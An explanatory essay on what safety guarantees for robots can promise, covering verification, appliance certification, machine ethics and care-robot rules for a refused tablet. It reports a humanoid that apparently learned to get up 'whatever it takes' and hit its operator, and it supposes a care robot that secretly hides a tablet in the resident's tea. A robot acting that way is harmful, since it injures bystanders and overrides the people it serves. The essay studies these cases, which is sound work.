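# Guaranteeing that robots do no harm: the limits of verification and what partial assurance can achieve

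## What would a guarantee that a robot never causes harm have to say?

Robot safety engineers try to prevent harm from machines that sense their surroundings and move under their own control, such as factory arms, driverless cars, humanoid robots that perform at public shows, and care robots that help old or disabled people at home. They limit a robot's strength and speed, test it, prove mathematical results about its software and put people in charge of it. Manufacturers, regulators and users want to know beforehand what promises this work can justify. A promise of "no harm" can mean different things, depending on what counts as harm, which conditions apply, and whether "no" means never or very rarely.

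An accident in China, reported in February 2026, shows why the wording of such a guarantee matters. A G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, lost its balance while performing for a crowd. According to the technology news site Futurism, a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck him on the nose, making it bleed.

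Eren Chen, who says he works for another robot firm, Booster Robotics, shared the footage and wrote that Unitree uses reinforcement learning, a kind of trial-and-error training that rewards a system for reaching a goal. He said this training had taught the robot to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". If Chen is right, the robot pursued its training goal without malfunctioning, and that goal took no account of a nearby face.

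This remains one man's claim. Futurism found other videos in which falling G1s often, but not always, thrash about. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in May 2026 and kept throwing kung-fu kicks after it fell. That fits Chen's account, but it would also fit a stored martial-arts routine that nobody stopped, and footage alone can't show whether training caused the thrashing.

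### Three promises about one robot

Take a care robot with wheels and one arm, in the flat of a woman of eighty-two. It fetches drinks, brings her tablets and calls her daughter if she falls. Its manufacturer could make any of these promises (the figures are invented):

- An absolute guarantee: "This robot will never harm the resident or anyone else, whatever happens."
- A conditional guarantee: "The arm will never press on a person with more than 50 newtons of force, as long as the sensor in the wrist reads correctly to within 5 newtons, the brake engages within a tenth of a second, the load weighs under two kilograms and nobody has altered the software."
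- A statistical guarantee: "We are 95% confident that the robot injures someone badly enough to need a doctor less than once in 100,000 hours of use, in homes like those in which we tested it."

A guarantee that a robot never causes harm has to cover every situation that could arise, including a kitchen fire, a visiting child who climbs on the robot's arm, and uses nobody has thought of yet. It also leaves "harm" undefined. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) suspect in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics have primed people to ask for promises about what a robot should never do.

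A conditional guarantee has the form "if A1, A2, A3 and A4 all hold, then the force stays below 50 newtons". *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop on verifying such machines, calls this the assumption/guarantee style and describes it as a basic pattern that many specifications follow. The manufacturer has to show separately that the conclusion follows from the assumptions and that the assumptions hold in the flat, next year as well as today. If the wrist sensor fails, the guarantee no longer protects the resident, even though it is still true, because it covers only robots with working sensors.

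A manufacturer can keep the statistical guarantee even if its robot injures someone. The 95% describes the strength of the evidence. If the true injury rate were at or above the stated limit, a test record as good as the one the manufacturer obtained would occur at most one time in twenty. Aviation engineers, for example, measure the safety of autopilot software in accidents per mile flown. Charisi and colleagues add that a rate alone may be a poor measure, because a malfunction in the air can kill hundreds of people, while a miscalculation on the road may kill nobody. A careful statistical guarantee therefore specifies the severity of the harm as well as its frequency.

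Some probabilities are calculated from a model rather than estimated from records. An engineer can model the flat mathematically, assign the resident a 2% chance of stepping backwards in any given second, and compute the chance of a collision. The resulting guarantee is conditional rather than statistical, even though it is stated as a probability, because it depends on the assumed 2%.

Suppose the organisers of the G1's show had made all three promises. The man's bleeding nose would have broken the promise "never harms anyone". It would not have broken "never strikes anyone, as long as everybody keeps two metres away", because he had stepped in to catch the robot, but a person trying to save an expensive robot will naturally come closer than that. The accident alone could not show whether "fewer than one injury in 100,000 hours" was true, because checking that requires knowing how many hours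 G1s have spent near people and how many people they have hurt.

### The vocabulary of checking

Engineers who want to guarantee that a robot never causes harm begin with a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do. A care robot's specification might include the line "if the resident has fallen, alert her daughter within thirty seconds".

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification. For example, a tester could lie on the floor of a mock-up flat two hundred times, in different rooms and positions, and time the alerts.

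Validation is checking that the specification, and the system in use, are what people actually need. If the daughter works night shifts with her phone off, and the alert should go to a neighbour, the robot would pass verification but fail validation. *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator* (Lam, 2025) describes a similar case from December 2025, in which a G1 copied the movements of an engineer wearing a motion-capture suit. When he tried a martial-arts kick while he and the robot faced the same way, the robot met the specification "copy the wearer's movements" perfectly and kicked him in the groin.

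Formal verification replaces the trials with mathematical proof. The engineer writes the requirement as a logical formula, φ, describes the system as a mathematical model, M, and tries to prove that φ holds in M, written M ⊨ φ. For the care robot, φ could be "whenever the resident has fallen, an alert eventually follows". The proof is about M, so it applies to the real robot only as far as M matches the robot and the flat it works in.

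Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a program examines every possible execution of the model. Suppose the model of the flat records which of four rooms the resident and the robot are each in, whether the robot's tray is full or empty, whether its battery is high, medium or low, and whether the resident has fallen. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 192 possible states. The checker follows every permitted step between states and either confirms that φ holds throughout or reports an execution that violates it. For example, it might find an execution in which the battery runs low, the robot goes to its charger and the alert stays pending forever, a sequence that two hundred trials in a mock-up flat could easily miss.

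Farrell and colleagues describe how researchers used model checking on a real robot, the Care-O-bot, which acts as a butler in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire. The researchers checked the decisions that follow from the high-level rules governing when it moves, speaks or changes its lights. Users could also compose new behaviours for the robot, so the team provided support for verifying those too.

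### Out from behind the fence

For decades few people needed to ask what a robot might do to a passer-by. Charisi and colleagues observe that the autonomous machines of the past fifty years either operated in a segregated space, the "working envelope", or could not do damage. *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, a 2018 survey by Dennis and Slavkovik, gives examples of both. Industrial robots and automated underground trains can seriously injure people, but they run in spaces that only trained staff may enter. Automated pool cleaners share their space with the public but are too weak to hurt anyone. Driverless cars, assisted-living devices and humanoids operate among people and are strong enough to injure them.

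The old division had exceptions. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, an entry about a humanoid that reportedly kicked a boy in the abdomen in Xinjiang in June 2026, lists among similar cases a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016. But the number of humanoids is almost certainly rising. Sol's *Robô humanoide atinge menina no rosto na China* (2026) cites analysts' estimate that about 15,000 were installed worldwide in 2025. China alone produced more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects to pass 100,000 for the year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). Installations and production are different measures, so these figures do not give a growth rate.

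Dennis and Slavkovik point to another change. Developers used to build an AI system for one purpose in one setting, and could deal with its ethical and legal problems before releasing it. Now anyone can buy general-purpose hardware and software and adapt them to tasks the maker never foresaw. Robot shows are an example. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by the Chinese news weekly 中国新闻周刊 on injuries at such shows, explains that science museums often ask for Unitree robots by name and that other companies then develop them further for performances. A park manager told the magazine that the price of one leading maker's humanoid had come down to 99,000 yuan in 2025 and that a complete beginner can easily learn to work the remote control. He also said that there is no common standard for how much protection is enough, so barriers, safety staff and age limits depend on each operator's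 conscience.

A person certifying an appliance can usually assume that switching it off makes it safe, but a two-legged robot needs constant control to stay upright and may topple when it loses power. A committee with more than 120 experts from 17 countries is preparing a safety standard for industrial mobile robots that need this constant control, and it aims to publish in about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

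### Where error enters

A robot works in a cycle that engineers call sense, plan and act. The care robot's software uses readings from its cameras and joint sensors to estimate where the robot, the furniture and the resident are. It predicts how the scene will change over the next few seconds, compares possible movements and chooses one. The motors carry out that movement, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In some robots, a learned program goes from sensor readings to motor commands in one step, with no separate plan that an engineer could read. Training such a program can produce behaviour that its designers did not write or foresee.

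Suppose the robot is bringing tea. Its depth camera may register a glass table as free floor, which is an error of sensing. Even if the sensing is right, the software may make an error of prediction, such as predicting that the resident will walk on to the sofa when she in fact turns back for her spectacles. The robot can also sense and predict correctly but make an error of choice. If its planner penalises collisions but not spills, the robot will brake hard and throw hot tea over her. Chen attributes the G1's fall to an error of choice. Movement can also go wrong on its own, when a wheel slips on a wet tile or a worn joint overshoots.

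Other people are also part of the cycle. A grandson may hang on the arm, just as the man at the show reached for the falling G1. At a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026) reports that an employee was steering the robot by remote control. A museum official said the employee had misjudged the safe distance, so the sensing and the choice that failed were the employee's.

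Small errors also add up. Suppose the planner keeps 35 centimetres between the robot and the resident. The camera may misplace her by 10 centimetres, and she walks another 30, at an ordinary pace of one metre a second, in the 0.3 seconds before the robot reacts. Either error alone would fit inside the margin, but together they come to 40 centimetres, and the robot hits her. A proof that the planner always keeps its 35 centimetres would still be correct, but it would rest on assumptions about the camera's accuracy and the robot's reaction time.

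The cause of an accident is often hard to find. In February 2026 a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its set path at a show in Chengdu and knocked down an elderly spectator, who was bruised. The account in 中国新闻周刊 does not give the cause. According to the AI Incident Database, nobody has established why the robot in Xinjiang kicked the boy either.

### When the task goes right and a person is wronged

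So far harm has meant a blow or a burn. Much of what a care robot does is also ethically sensitive, meaning that whether it acts rightly depends on people's interests as well as on whether it completes the task. Suppose the resident slips in the bathroom. The robot notices within seconds, calls her daughter and sends a picture so that the daughter can judge how bad the fall is. Every stage of the cycle has worked and the alert meets its specification. But the resident was undressed, she had never agreed to pictures, and her son-in-law was holding the phone, so the robot has wronged her while helping her. Many people would accept the embarrassment for a quick rescue, but whoever wrote the specification made that judgement about her interests without asking her.

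Real incidents are often hard to classify. In March 2026 a humanoid advertising a tutoring centre on the streets of Macau frightened a woman in her seventies, and an argument followed. She told the police that she felt unwell, and she went to hospital. Sol reports that the police told the news agency Lusa the robot never touched her. An employee of the centre was operating it, and nothing in the police account suggests a malfunction. People could disagree about whether the centre wronged her or only startled her, and counting injuries would not help them decide.

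Farrell and colleagues list privacy and respect for human autonomy, alongside safety, among the qualities that engineers should specify and evaluate in autonomous systems. China's industry ministry has gone further by proposing a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. According to Global Times, users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance, and robots would need automatic privacy safeguards in private settings and could not encourage emotional dependence. The care robot's manufacturer would have to add promises of this sort to the ones it has already made, because the evening in the bathroom violated neither the 50-newton limit nor the promised injury rate.

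## How is an ordinary appliance judged safe, and does the same approach work for robots?

The resident of the flat also owns a kettle, which can scald her badly. Its manufacturer didn't promise that it would never hurt anyone, but did have to look for the ways it could do harm, deal with them and test the result before selling it. Some people think a robot's manufacturer should not have to do more than this.

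### How a kettle reaches the shop

The kettle's designers start by listing hazards. Boiling water can spill, steam can burn a hand, mains current runs close to water, and a kettle that boils dry can start a fire. The designers estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, then look for remedies in a set order. They first try to change the design, for example by shortening the cord so that a toddler can't reach it. If a hazard remains, they add a guard or an automatic device, such as a cut-out that switches off an empty kettle. They use warnings only for what is left, because a warning helps only people who read it and act on it.

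Lawn mowers have a guard over the blades, lift doors have a sensor and ovens have a light that warns of a hot surface, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) point out in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*. People also limit where they use dangerous things, and don't normally light a barbecue indoors or take a chainsaw into a day-care centre.

A laboratory then tests samples of the kettle against a product standard. For household appliances this is usually the IEC 60335 series, which has one part with general requirements and many more for particular products, such as kettles or tumble dryers. Testers push a probe shaped like a finger into the openings to see whether it touches a live part. They also measure how hot the surfaces get and run the kettle with no water in it. People do switch on empty kettles, so the manufacturer has to allow for this as foreseeable misuse.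 The general part mostly leaves out the risks to children who play with an appliance.

According to Charisi and colleagues, a certificate confirms that the manufacturer has taken every necessary step to avoid or reduce foreseeable risks, for a tool that is used within set limits and properly maintained. This is close to a conditional guarantee, and many buyers may think it covers more. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the committees that write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A certified kettle therefore still carries a residual risk, which regulators and buyers tolerate because the kettle is useful.

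Machines that have been tested for safety still hurt people. The US Fire Administration estimated that clothes dryers caused about 2,900 fires a year in American residential buildings between 2008 and 2010, killing five people and injuring a hundred in an average year. Failure to clean the dryers was the leading contributing factor. Most of the dryers had presumably passed a safety standard before sale. American homes had about 90 million dryers at the time, so there was about one fire a year for every 30,000 machines.

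Sometimes the remaining risk turns out to be higher than people will tolerate. In 2015 Whirlpool announced that fluff could catch fire on the heating element of several million tumble dryers sold in Britain since 2004, under names such as Hotpoint and Indesit. It sent engineers to modify them. In 2019, under government pressure, it recalled up to 500,000 dryers that the engineers had not yet reached. By then the fault had probably caused hundreds of fires. Fluff near a heater is a familiar hazard, but the dryers had still gone on sale, so regulators need to keep monitoring a product after it reaches the shops.

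### The double-standard argument

Someone who finds it unreasonable to demand a harmless robot can argue like this:

1. Shops may sell kettles, dryers and chainsaws, although some of these machines will hurt people.
2. This is acceptable because manufacturers have reduced the foreseeable hazards, and the remaining risk is tolerable given what the machines are good for.
3. A robot is also a machine that does useful work and carries some risk.
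4. So anyone who accepts the kettle, but rejects every robot until its manufacturer can guarantee zero harm, is applying a double standard.

The argument is a good reason to reject the demand for an absolute guarantee. Although robots are more complicated than kettles, people also accept cars, medicines and surgeons without a promise of zero harm. But the argument doesn't show that the remaining risk of any particular robot is tolerable, or that the tests used for kettles would measure it. A buyer who wants evidence that a care robot is at least as safe as a dryer is holding both to the same standard.

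The philosopher Erica Neely makes a similar argument about people in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). She asks why we assume that a random stranger won't hurt us on purpose but refuse to assume the same of a complex machine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins had argued that society restrains dangerous people by imprisoning them. Neely replies that society imprisons only those who have already broken the rules and doesn't restrict everyone in advance. She is right about that, but our confidence in strangers comes from a lifetime among people. Nobody has such experience with a new model of robot, so its manufacturer has to supply other evidence.

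The public may apply a double standard whatever philosophers conclude. According to *A Review of Future and Ethical Perspectives of Robotics and AI* (2018), a driving system that saved many lives overall would still be socially unacceptable if it killed people through unpredictable behaviour. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the public has so far been more tolerant than that. But what people accept is a poor guide to what they ought to accept. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of location tracking on phones, which people put up with even though it may violate their privacy.

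### Where a robot stops resembling a kettle

A kettle can be on or off, its lid can be open or shut, and it can be empty, properly filled or overfull. That makes twelve combinations, and a tester can try them all in a morning. A robot that chooses among ten movements ten times in a row has ten billion possible sequences, and testing them all at one a minute would take about 19,000 years.

This matters less if the robot is weak or fenced off. As Veres observes in *How can we ensure robots make the right decisions?*, the difficulty comes with robots that help a person assemble something, since a machine powerful enough to be useful may also be powerful enough to injure. Limits on force and speed can cover many movements at once, but a care robot too weak to hurt anyone may also be too weak to help the resident out of a chair.

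Appliances, like robots, can hurt people even when they are neither broken nor misused. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, as Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) note in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, but a kettle in perfect order can scald people, and a medicine can have severe side effects even when a patient takes it correctly. The difference is that the manufacturer of a chainsaw knows where the danger is and can put a guard there, while the danger from the care robot depends on which movement the software selects and may come from the arm, the wheels or the tea.

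A robot can also wrong someone without injuring her. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, imagines a seriously ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her without hurting her. A kettle can't do anything comparable, and a list of burns, shocks and fires would not include this kind of wrong.

A dishwasher is also safer because it works inside a box, where it can't hit anyone. The philosopher Scott Robbins calls this "envelopment", and has suggested that driverless cars would need something similar, such as zones with special road signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object in *Making Moral Machines* that such zones could make people less safe overall, because human drivers, who may be more dangerous, would do all the driving everywhere else. A car could also break down inside the zone,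 or an animal could get in. But the appliance approach already works to some extent for robots with a narrow job. The IEC 60335 series includes a part for robotic lawn mowers, which move about on their own but have a blade in a known place and use it only to cut grass.

A laboratory can test a few kettles and apply the results to the rest, because the factory makes them all alike and they change only through wear. A robot's manufacturer can change the behaviour of every robot overnight with a software update, which may introduce a new hazard, and the old test results may no longer apply. Updates can also remove a hazard much faster than a repair engineer can. Cars already receive such updates. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because regulators thought its driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it delivered the remedy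 as a software update. Whirlpool, by contrast, was still looking for its dryers four years after the first warning.

Many units of an ordinary product can also share a fault. Whirlpool's dryers had a fault that let fluff cause fires, and a side effect missed in drug trials can reach everyone who takes the drug. The dryer fires happened one at a time over years because fluff builds up at a different rate in each home. But if a bad update makes 10,000 care robots misjudge distances, they could all start doing so on the same morning. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by sending the update to a hundred robots first and waiting, though that helps only if the fault appears quickly.

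A robot may have to choose who bears a risk. Veres describes a car that must either hit a vehicle that has suddenly appeared or brake so hard that the one behind runs into it. Designers of ordinary products make such choices too; a tall, heavy car, for example, may protect its passengers at the expense of pedestrians. The philosopher Alejandro Rosas argues in Poulsen and colleagues that the law should constrain what a driverless car does in these dilemmas, so that the car does not need to reason about ethics. Even then, someone would have to examine the rule the car follows as well as its brakes, and tests for overheating or electric shock do not cover such rules.

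### Certificates for tools and licences for people

Charisi and colleagues list surgeons and drivers alongside chainsaws as potential sources of harm, but society judges the people differently from the tool. A chainsaw is certified for use within set limits, while a surgeon or driver must pass an examination, sometimes repeatedly, to show the understanding and skill that the work requires. A robot that makes its own decisions in a busy flat seems in some ways closer to the driver than to the chainsaw.

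A driving test takes less than an hour and covers a tiny fraction of the situations a driver will meet, but it is informative because the examiner already knows a lot about human beings. The examiner can assume that a learner who brakes for one pedestrian will brake for others, whatever they are wearing, and that the learner knows running people over is wrong. In 2017, Charisi and colleagues used a puzzle called Cake or Death to illustrate how little of this carries over to machines. In the puzzle, a machine is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. A current language model would pick the cake, but an examiner still would not know what other common sense it lacked, and so could not tell whether a good result on one set of questions would hold for the next.

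Licensed people also have something to lose. A surgeon who cuts corners may lose her licence and her income, and most surgeons care about their patients anyway. Charisi and colleagues argue that a machine's motivation to behave well always comes from outside, through its design. Taking away a robot's licence puts pressure on its manufacturer but doesn't affect the robot's judgement. One advantage of testing robots is that when one passes, the examiner can infer a good deal about every copy with the same hardware and software, at least until the next update.

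The ethical Turing test is the nearest thing to an examination in moral judgement. A machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Charisi and colleagues warn that all the old objections to Alan Turing's original test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, also apply here. For example, a machine might match the ethicist's answers because it has seen similar dilemmas before. A written dilemma also supplies the facts that matter, so a robot could do well on the test and still fail to notice such facts in a real situation. To avoid sending the picture from the bathroom, the care robot would have had to notice that the resident was undressed and recognise this as a reason not to send it.

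### Does a robot need to reason about ethics?

Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent behaves well because its designers built it to. Formosa and Ryan explain that even a kettle with a circuit-breaker counts as one. So does a cash machine, which pays out the right amount without any representation of honesty in its program. An explicit ethical agent has ethical principles or values represented in its software and uses them to decide what to do.

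Dyrkolbotn and colleagues draw the distinction differently, because regulators often can't see how a complex system reasons. In their account, a machine meets an expectation implicitly if it lacks the ability to violate it. To show that a robotic floor cleaner is implicitly safe around toddlers, the manufacturer has to establish that the cleaner never pushes one down the stairs. The manufacturer could guarantee this by listing everything that might happen in the home and every computation the cleaner might perform, and finding no such push, but nobody can make such a list for an open environment.

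Their definition of the explicit kind has two conditions. Let A be the set of options open to the robot at a given moment. The robot is an explicit ethical agent at A if:

- the theory that best predicts its behaviour identifies some of the options in A as ethical, and
- nobody can guarantee that it will always choose one of those options.

The manufacturer of an explicitly ethical floor cleaner can therefore promise that the robot will always consider certain things, such as what might happen to a toddler near the stairs, but not that the push will never happen. This limit follows partly from how Dyrkolbotn and colleagues define "explicitly ethical". Under Moor's definition, a robot could reason from explicit principles and still be predictable enough for someone to prove things about its choices.

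However the terms are defined, developers can evaluate an implicit ethical agent's moral choices while they are still building it. Dennis and Slavkovik consider the implicit kind clearly better for that reason, but they add that explicit ethical agency is the only option where a robot's surroundings are unpredictable or too complex.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject that last step. They call a robot that reasons morally without a person's direct input an artificial moral agent, and they think nobody has given a good reason to build one. They argue that if the aim is to prevent harm, engineers should treat robots as they treated mowers and lift doors, and call the result a safe robot. If every device that could hurt someone needed moral reasoning, phones, fridges and kettles would need it too. They also argue that a machine can work in a morally important setting without having a moral role.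 For example, Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

Formosa and Ryan agree that safety is enough for a toaster, but not for some other machines. A robot that is merely safe won't push anyone into a river, but it won't try to rescue someone who falls in. A robot nurse that decides whom to treat first has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. A care robot designed only for safety might insist that a patient take her medicine after she has decided not to. They argue that in such cases a robot may need to make moral judgements if leaving them to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Fossa points out that a robot that froze whenever a moral question came up would no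 longer work autonomously and would lose much of its appeal.

These cases don't quite prove that a robot needs to reason about ethics. The care robot's manufacturer could write a rule that if the resident refuses her tablets, the robot reminds her once, records the refusal and tells the nurse. The rule respects her choice, and a robot that follows it is still an implicit ethical agent. But she might refuse because a fever has confused her, or the tablet might be one she can't safely miss. The manufacturer can write rules for these situations only if somebody thinks of them first. The dispute depends largely on how many situations the designers will fail to foresee, and on whether the robot's own reasoning would handle them better than a simple default such as calling a person.

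A car with a built-in breathalyser shows how hard it can be to decide what is safe. Suppose a woman has had a few drinks at home, her partner attacks her, and the car won't start when she tries to escape. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use the case to argue that the right answer depends on details and that nobody knows how to program it. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car without moral reasoning already has a fixed answer, which takes no account of the danger she is in. They are right that a decision still gets made, because the designer makes it in advance without knowing her situation. But a car that can make exceptions may also make one for a drunk driver who invents an emergency, so it isn't obvious that such a car would hurt fewer people.

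Not all machine ethicists want to sell such machines. The roboticist Alan Winfield wrote in Poulsen and colleagues that a moratorium on selling explicit ethical agents seemed premature, because the only ones were a few laboratory prototypes. He doubted that it would be wise to use them in the real world, and thought they would need tougher verification and validation than other robots. It has since become harder to tell which robots are explicit ethical agents, because a robot that takes instructions through a large language model can discuss right and wrong fluently whether or not this governs what its arm does.

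Adam Poulsen, the lead author, proposes a combination in which safe design always takes priority. His example is an autonomous wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. To preserve an impatient user's independence, the chair can let her steer, but if she is about to hit something, it locks the controls and resumes driving itself. An engineer could test the stopping function much like a safety device on an appliance, separately from the decision about when to hand over control. But giving safe design fixed priority is a moral choice, because the chair will stop the user even if she is trying to push through a half-open door to escape a fire.

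## Can "do no harm" be turned into a rule that a machine can be checked against?

A tester can check whether a care robot reminds the resident once about her tablets, records her refusal and tells the nurse. "Do no harm" is much harder to check, because somebody first has to write it as a specification precise enough that everything the robot might do in the flat either clearly satisfies it or clearly breaks it.

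The best-known attempt to turn "do no harm" into a rule for machines is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 short story. It forbids a robot to "injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Asimov used the law mainly as a source of plots, and many of his stories are about how it goes wrong. Sharkey (2017) argues in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that there is no simple way to translate the law into code. Each part of it depends on something that would be hard for a robot to detect or predict.

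### The First Law, clause by clause

**"Injure."** The robot has to predict what each of its movements will do to the resident's body. A wrist sensor can measure force, but the effect also depends on what touches her. Fifty newtons is a firm push from a padded hand but could break an old woman's skin if it came from the corner of a metal tray. Some injuries take months to appear. If the robot fetches everything for her, she walks less and her legs weaken. Sharkey observes that Asimov's laws seem to be about short-term physical safety, although a robot can also cause long-term physical harm, psychological trauma or emotional upset.

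To apply the law's phrase "a human being", the robot has to recognise a grandson asleep under a blanket as a person, and a coat on a chair as a coat. A more cautious detector will keep stopping the robot for coats, while a less cautious one may miss the grandson. The law doesn't specify how often either mistake is acceptable. In Asimov's later novels, the people of the planet Solaria build robots that recognise only those with a Solarian accent as human. A real manufacturer could accidentally do something similar by training a detector on pictures of standing adults and leaving out crawling toddlers.

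The "through inaction" clause requires the robot to compare the outcome of doing nothing with the outcome of every other action open to it. It also makes the robot responsible for any harm it could have prevented, including a fall in the street outside. In Asimov's "Little Lost Robot", robots keep rushing to rescue people from radiation too weak to hurt them, and the radiation destroys the robots, so the engineers remove the clause. But without it, a robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

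A robot **allows** a harm only if the harm was coming and the robot could have stopped it. Most people would add that stopping it must have been the robot's responsibility. If the resident climbs on a stool to water her plants, the robot could prevent a fall by taking the stool away, but she may reasonably think the risk is hers to take. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm forbid everything risky, until people have nothing left to do.

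A detective in Asimov's fiction points out that a robot can poison somebody if it doesn't know what it is putting in the food. He restates the First Law so that it covers only harm the robot knows about. A robot could obey that version, but a manufacturer could then improve its robots' compliance by giving them worse sensors, because they would know about less of the harm they cause.

### A medical principle for robots

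*Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) begins with a narrower rule, which medical ethicists call the principle of nonmaleficence. It requires an agent to avoid directly causing harm within some sphere of responsibility. The principle treats causing harm as worse than allowing it, and it forbids killing one person to save five. Hutler and colleagues think the First Law does not clearly separate this duty from the duty to help people.

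Hutler and colleagues argue that healthcare robots need the "do no harm" principle because of the people they work with. A nurse has a duty not to harm her patient, and she shouldn't be able to escape it by sending a robot instead. So she may give the robot a task only if she reasonably believes that it won't violate her own obligations. They call this the Partnership Principle, and allow that it may not apply to a machine that can do little damage, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into someone's toe.

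To follow even this narrower rule, a robot has to recognise dangers. One member of the team is developing a "harm ontology", a network of facts that links the properties of objects to the vulnerabilities of people. Camera software would identify the objects and people in the room, and the network would show which objects endanger which people. A pill on the floor, for example, is a minor hazard to the resident but could choke a visiting toddler. The developers also want to include emotional, financial and reputational harms, but it is much less clear what a camera should look for to detect a harm such as humiliation.

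Designers also have to decide which harms count. A surgical robot has to cut the patient open but must not nick an artery. The care robot should remove a plaster when needed, even if this hurts the resident slightly.

A robot's sphere of responsibility depends on what it can do and which tasks it has taken on. In an example from Hutler and colleagues, a robot that can't climb stairs can't be responsible for preventing a fall on the floor above, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can perceive the fall. Failing to act sometimes counts as causing harm, as when a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient. By the same reasoning, a care robot whose job is to bring someone's tablets causes harm if it fails to bring them. It may also have to stop a young child from swallowing a small object, but perhaps not stop a competent adult from doing something risky, so someone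 has to decide who is competent.

Hutler and colleagues call present robots semi-autonomous agents and compare them with young children and dogs. Adults teach children right and wrong through examples and expect them to work out the general principles as they grow up. Hutler and colleagues argue that present robots lack this potential. A search-and-rescue dog is a closer comparison. A trainer could perhaps teach it to go to children first, but nobody expects it to weigh one victim's chance of survival against another's life expectancy. Dogs have also evolved alongside people for thousands of years, and trainers have methods that suit them, but nobody has comparable methods for robots.

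Rules written for human professionals may therefore suit robots poorly. Under medical ethics, a nurse may sometimes challenge a patient's refusal if it isn't fully autonomous, for example because the patient is confused. Hutler and colleagues doubt that we want a robot to make that judgement. The comparison with dogs is also imperfect, because a handler usually knows roughly what her dog can't do, while a robot's fluent talk about right and wrong may make its limits harder to see.

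### Three rules for a refused tablet

One lunchtime the resident pushes her tablets away. Such refusals are common. In *Blurred lines*, a study of home-based care, refusing or resisting care was the most common ethical challenge, and everyone interviewed found it difficult to respect patients' autonomy without putting them at risk. The care robot's designers could give it any of these rules:

- **Never override the user.** This works well if the tablets make her drowsy and she wants to be awake for a visit. But if a fever has confused her, she may refuse her antibiotic and tell the robot not to call anyone. The robot obeys, and her daughter finds her seriously ill the next morning.
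- **Always prevent physical injury.** Missing a heart tablet raises her risk of a stroke, so the robot follows her from room to room and finally hides the tablet in her tea. The tablet may also make her dizzy enough to fall. Both taking it and missing it carry some risk of injury, so no action can satisfy the rule.
- **Report every refusal.** The robot tells the nurse each time she skips a vitamin pill, and the nurse stops reading the messages before the one about the heart tablet arrives. If the reports go to the daughter, they may reveal an antidepressant that the resident wanted to keep private. She might then start accepting every tablet and dropping it into a plant pot, and the robot's record would look perfect.

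Vague terms cause some of these failures. A second reminder might or might not count as overriding her, and "later" might or might not be a refusal. Designers can settle such questions by choosing a definition. *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes Dori, a robot built to stop recommending a medicine after three prompts and send a record to the user's family and medical staff. A tester can check whether it does this. But if a robot counts three unanswered prompts as a refusal, it will also count a woman who has collapsed in the next room as refusing her tablets.

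Duties can also conflict even when every term is clear. If the resident says "don't tell anyone", the robot can't both obey her and report the refusal. Model checking can find this conflict before the robot reaches the flat, but it can't determine which rule should take priority. If the designers gave the rules a fixed ranking, the robot would do harm whenever the higher rule was the wrong one to follow. If they had the robot weigh the duties in each case instead, it would need the judgement that the rules were supposed to replace.

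Sometimes people disagree about what the robot should do. Kim and colleagues asked 25 medical workers, including nurses, and 22 care workers about a man who has nearly fallen twice and lets a robot watch him in the bathroom, but doesn't want it to watch him undress. The medical workers were more inclined to say that the robot should stop filming at once if he told it to, with an average score of 5.28 against the care workers' 3.82. Both groups opposed the robot giving up immediately when someone refuses a medicine.

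Kim and colleagues based Dori's ethical settings on the care workers' judgements. They assumed that older people want the same things as their families, which avoids much of the problem of a user refusing a tablet. But they found a way to reduce the disagreement about the bathroom by having Dori use only the positions of the user's joints, which its software extracts from the camera images.

A larger survey might not settle the matter either. Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to judge a human or robot carer whose patient refused medication. People found it more acceptable for the carer to respect the refusal, but considered the carer more competent and trustworthy if it put the patient's health first. A manufacturer that wanted both approval and trust would find these results hard to reconcile.

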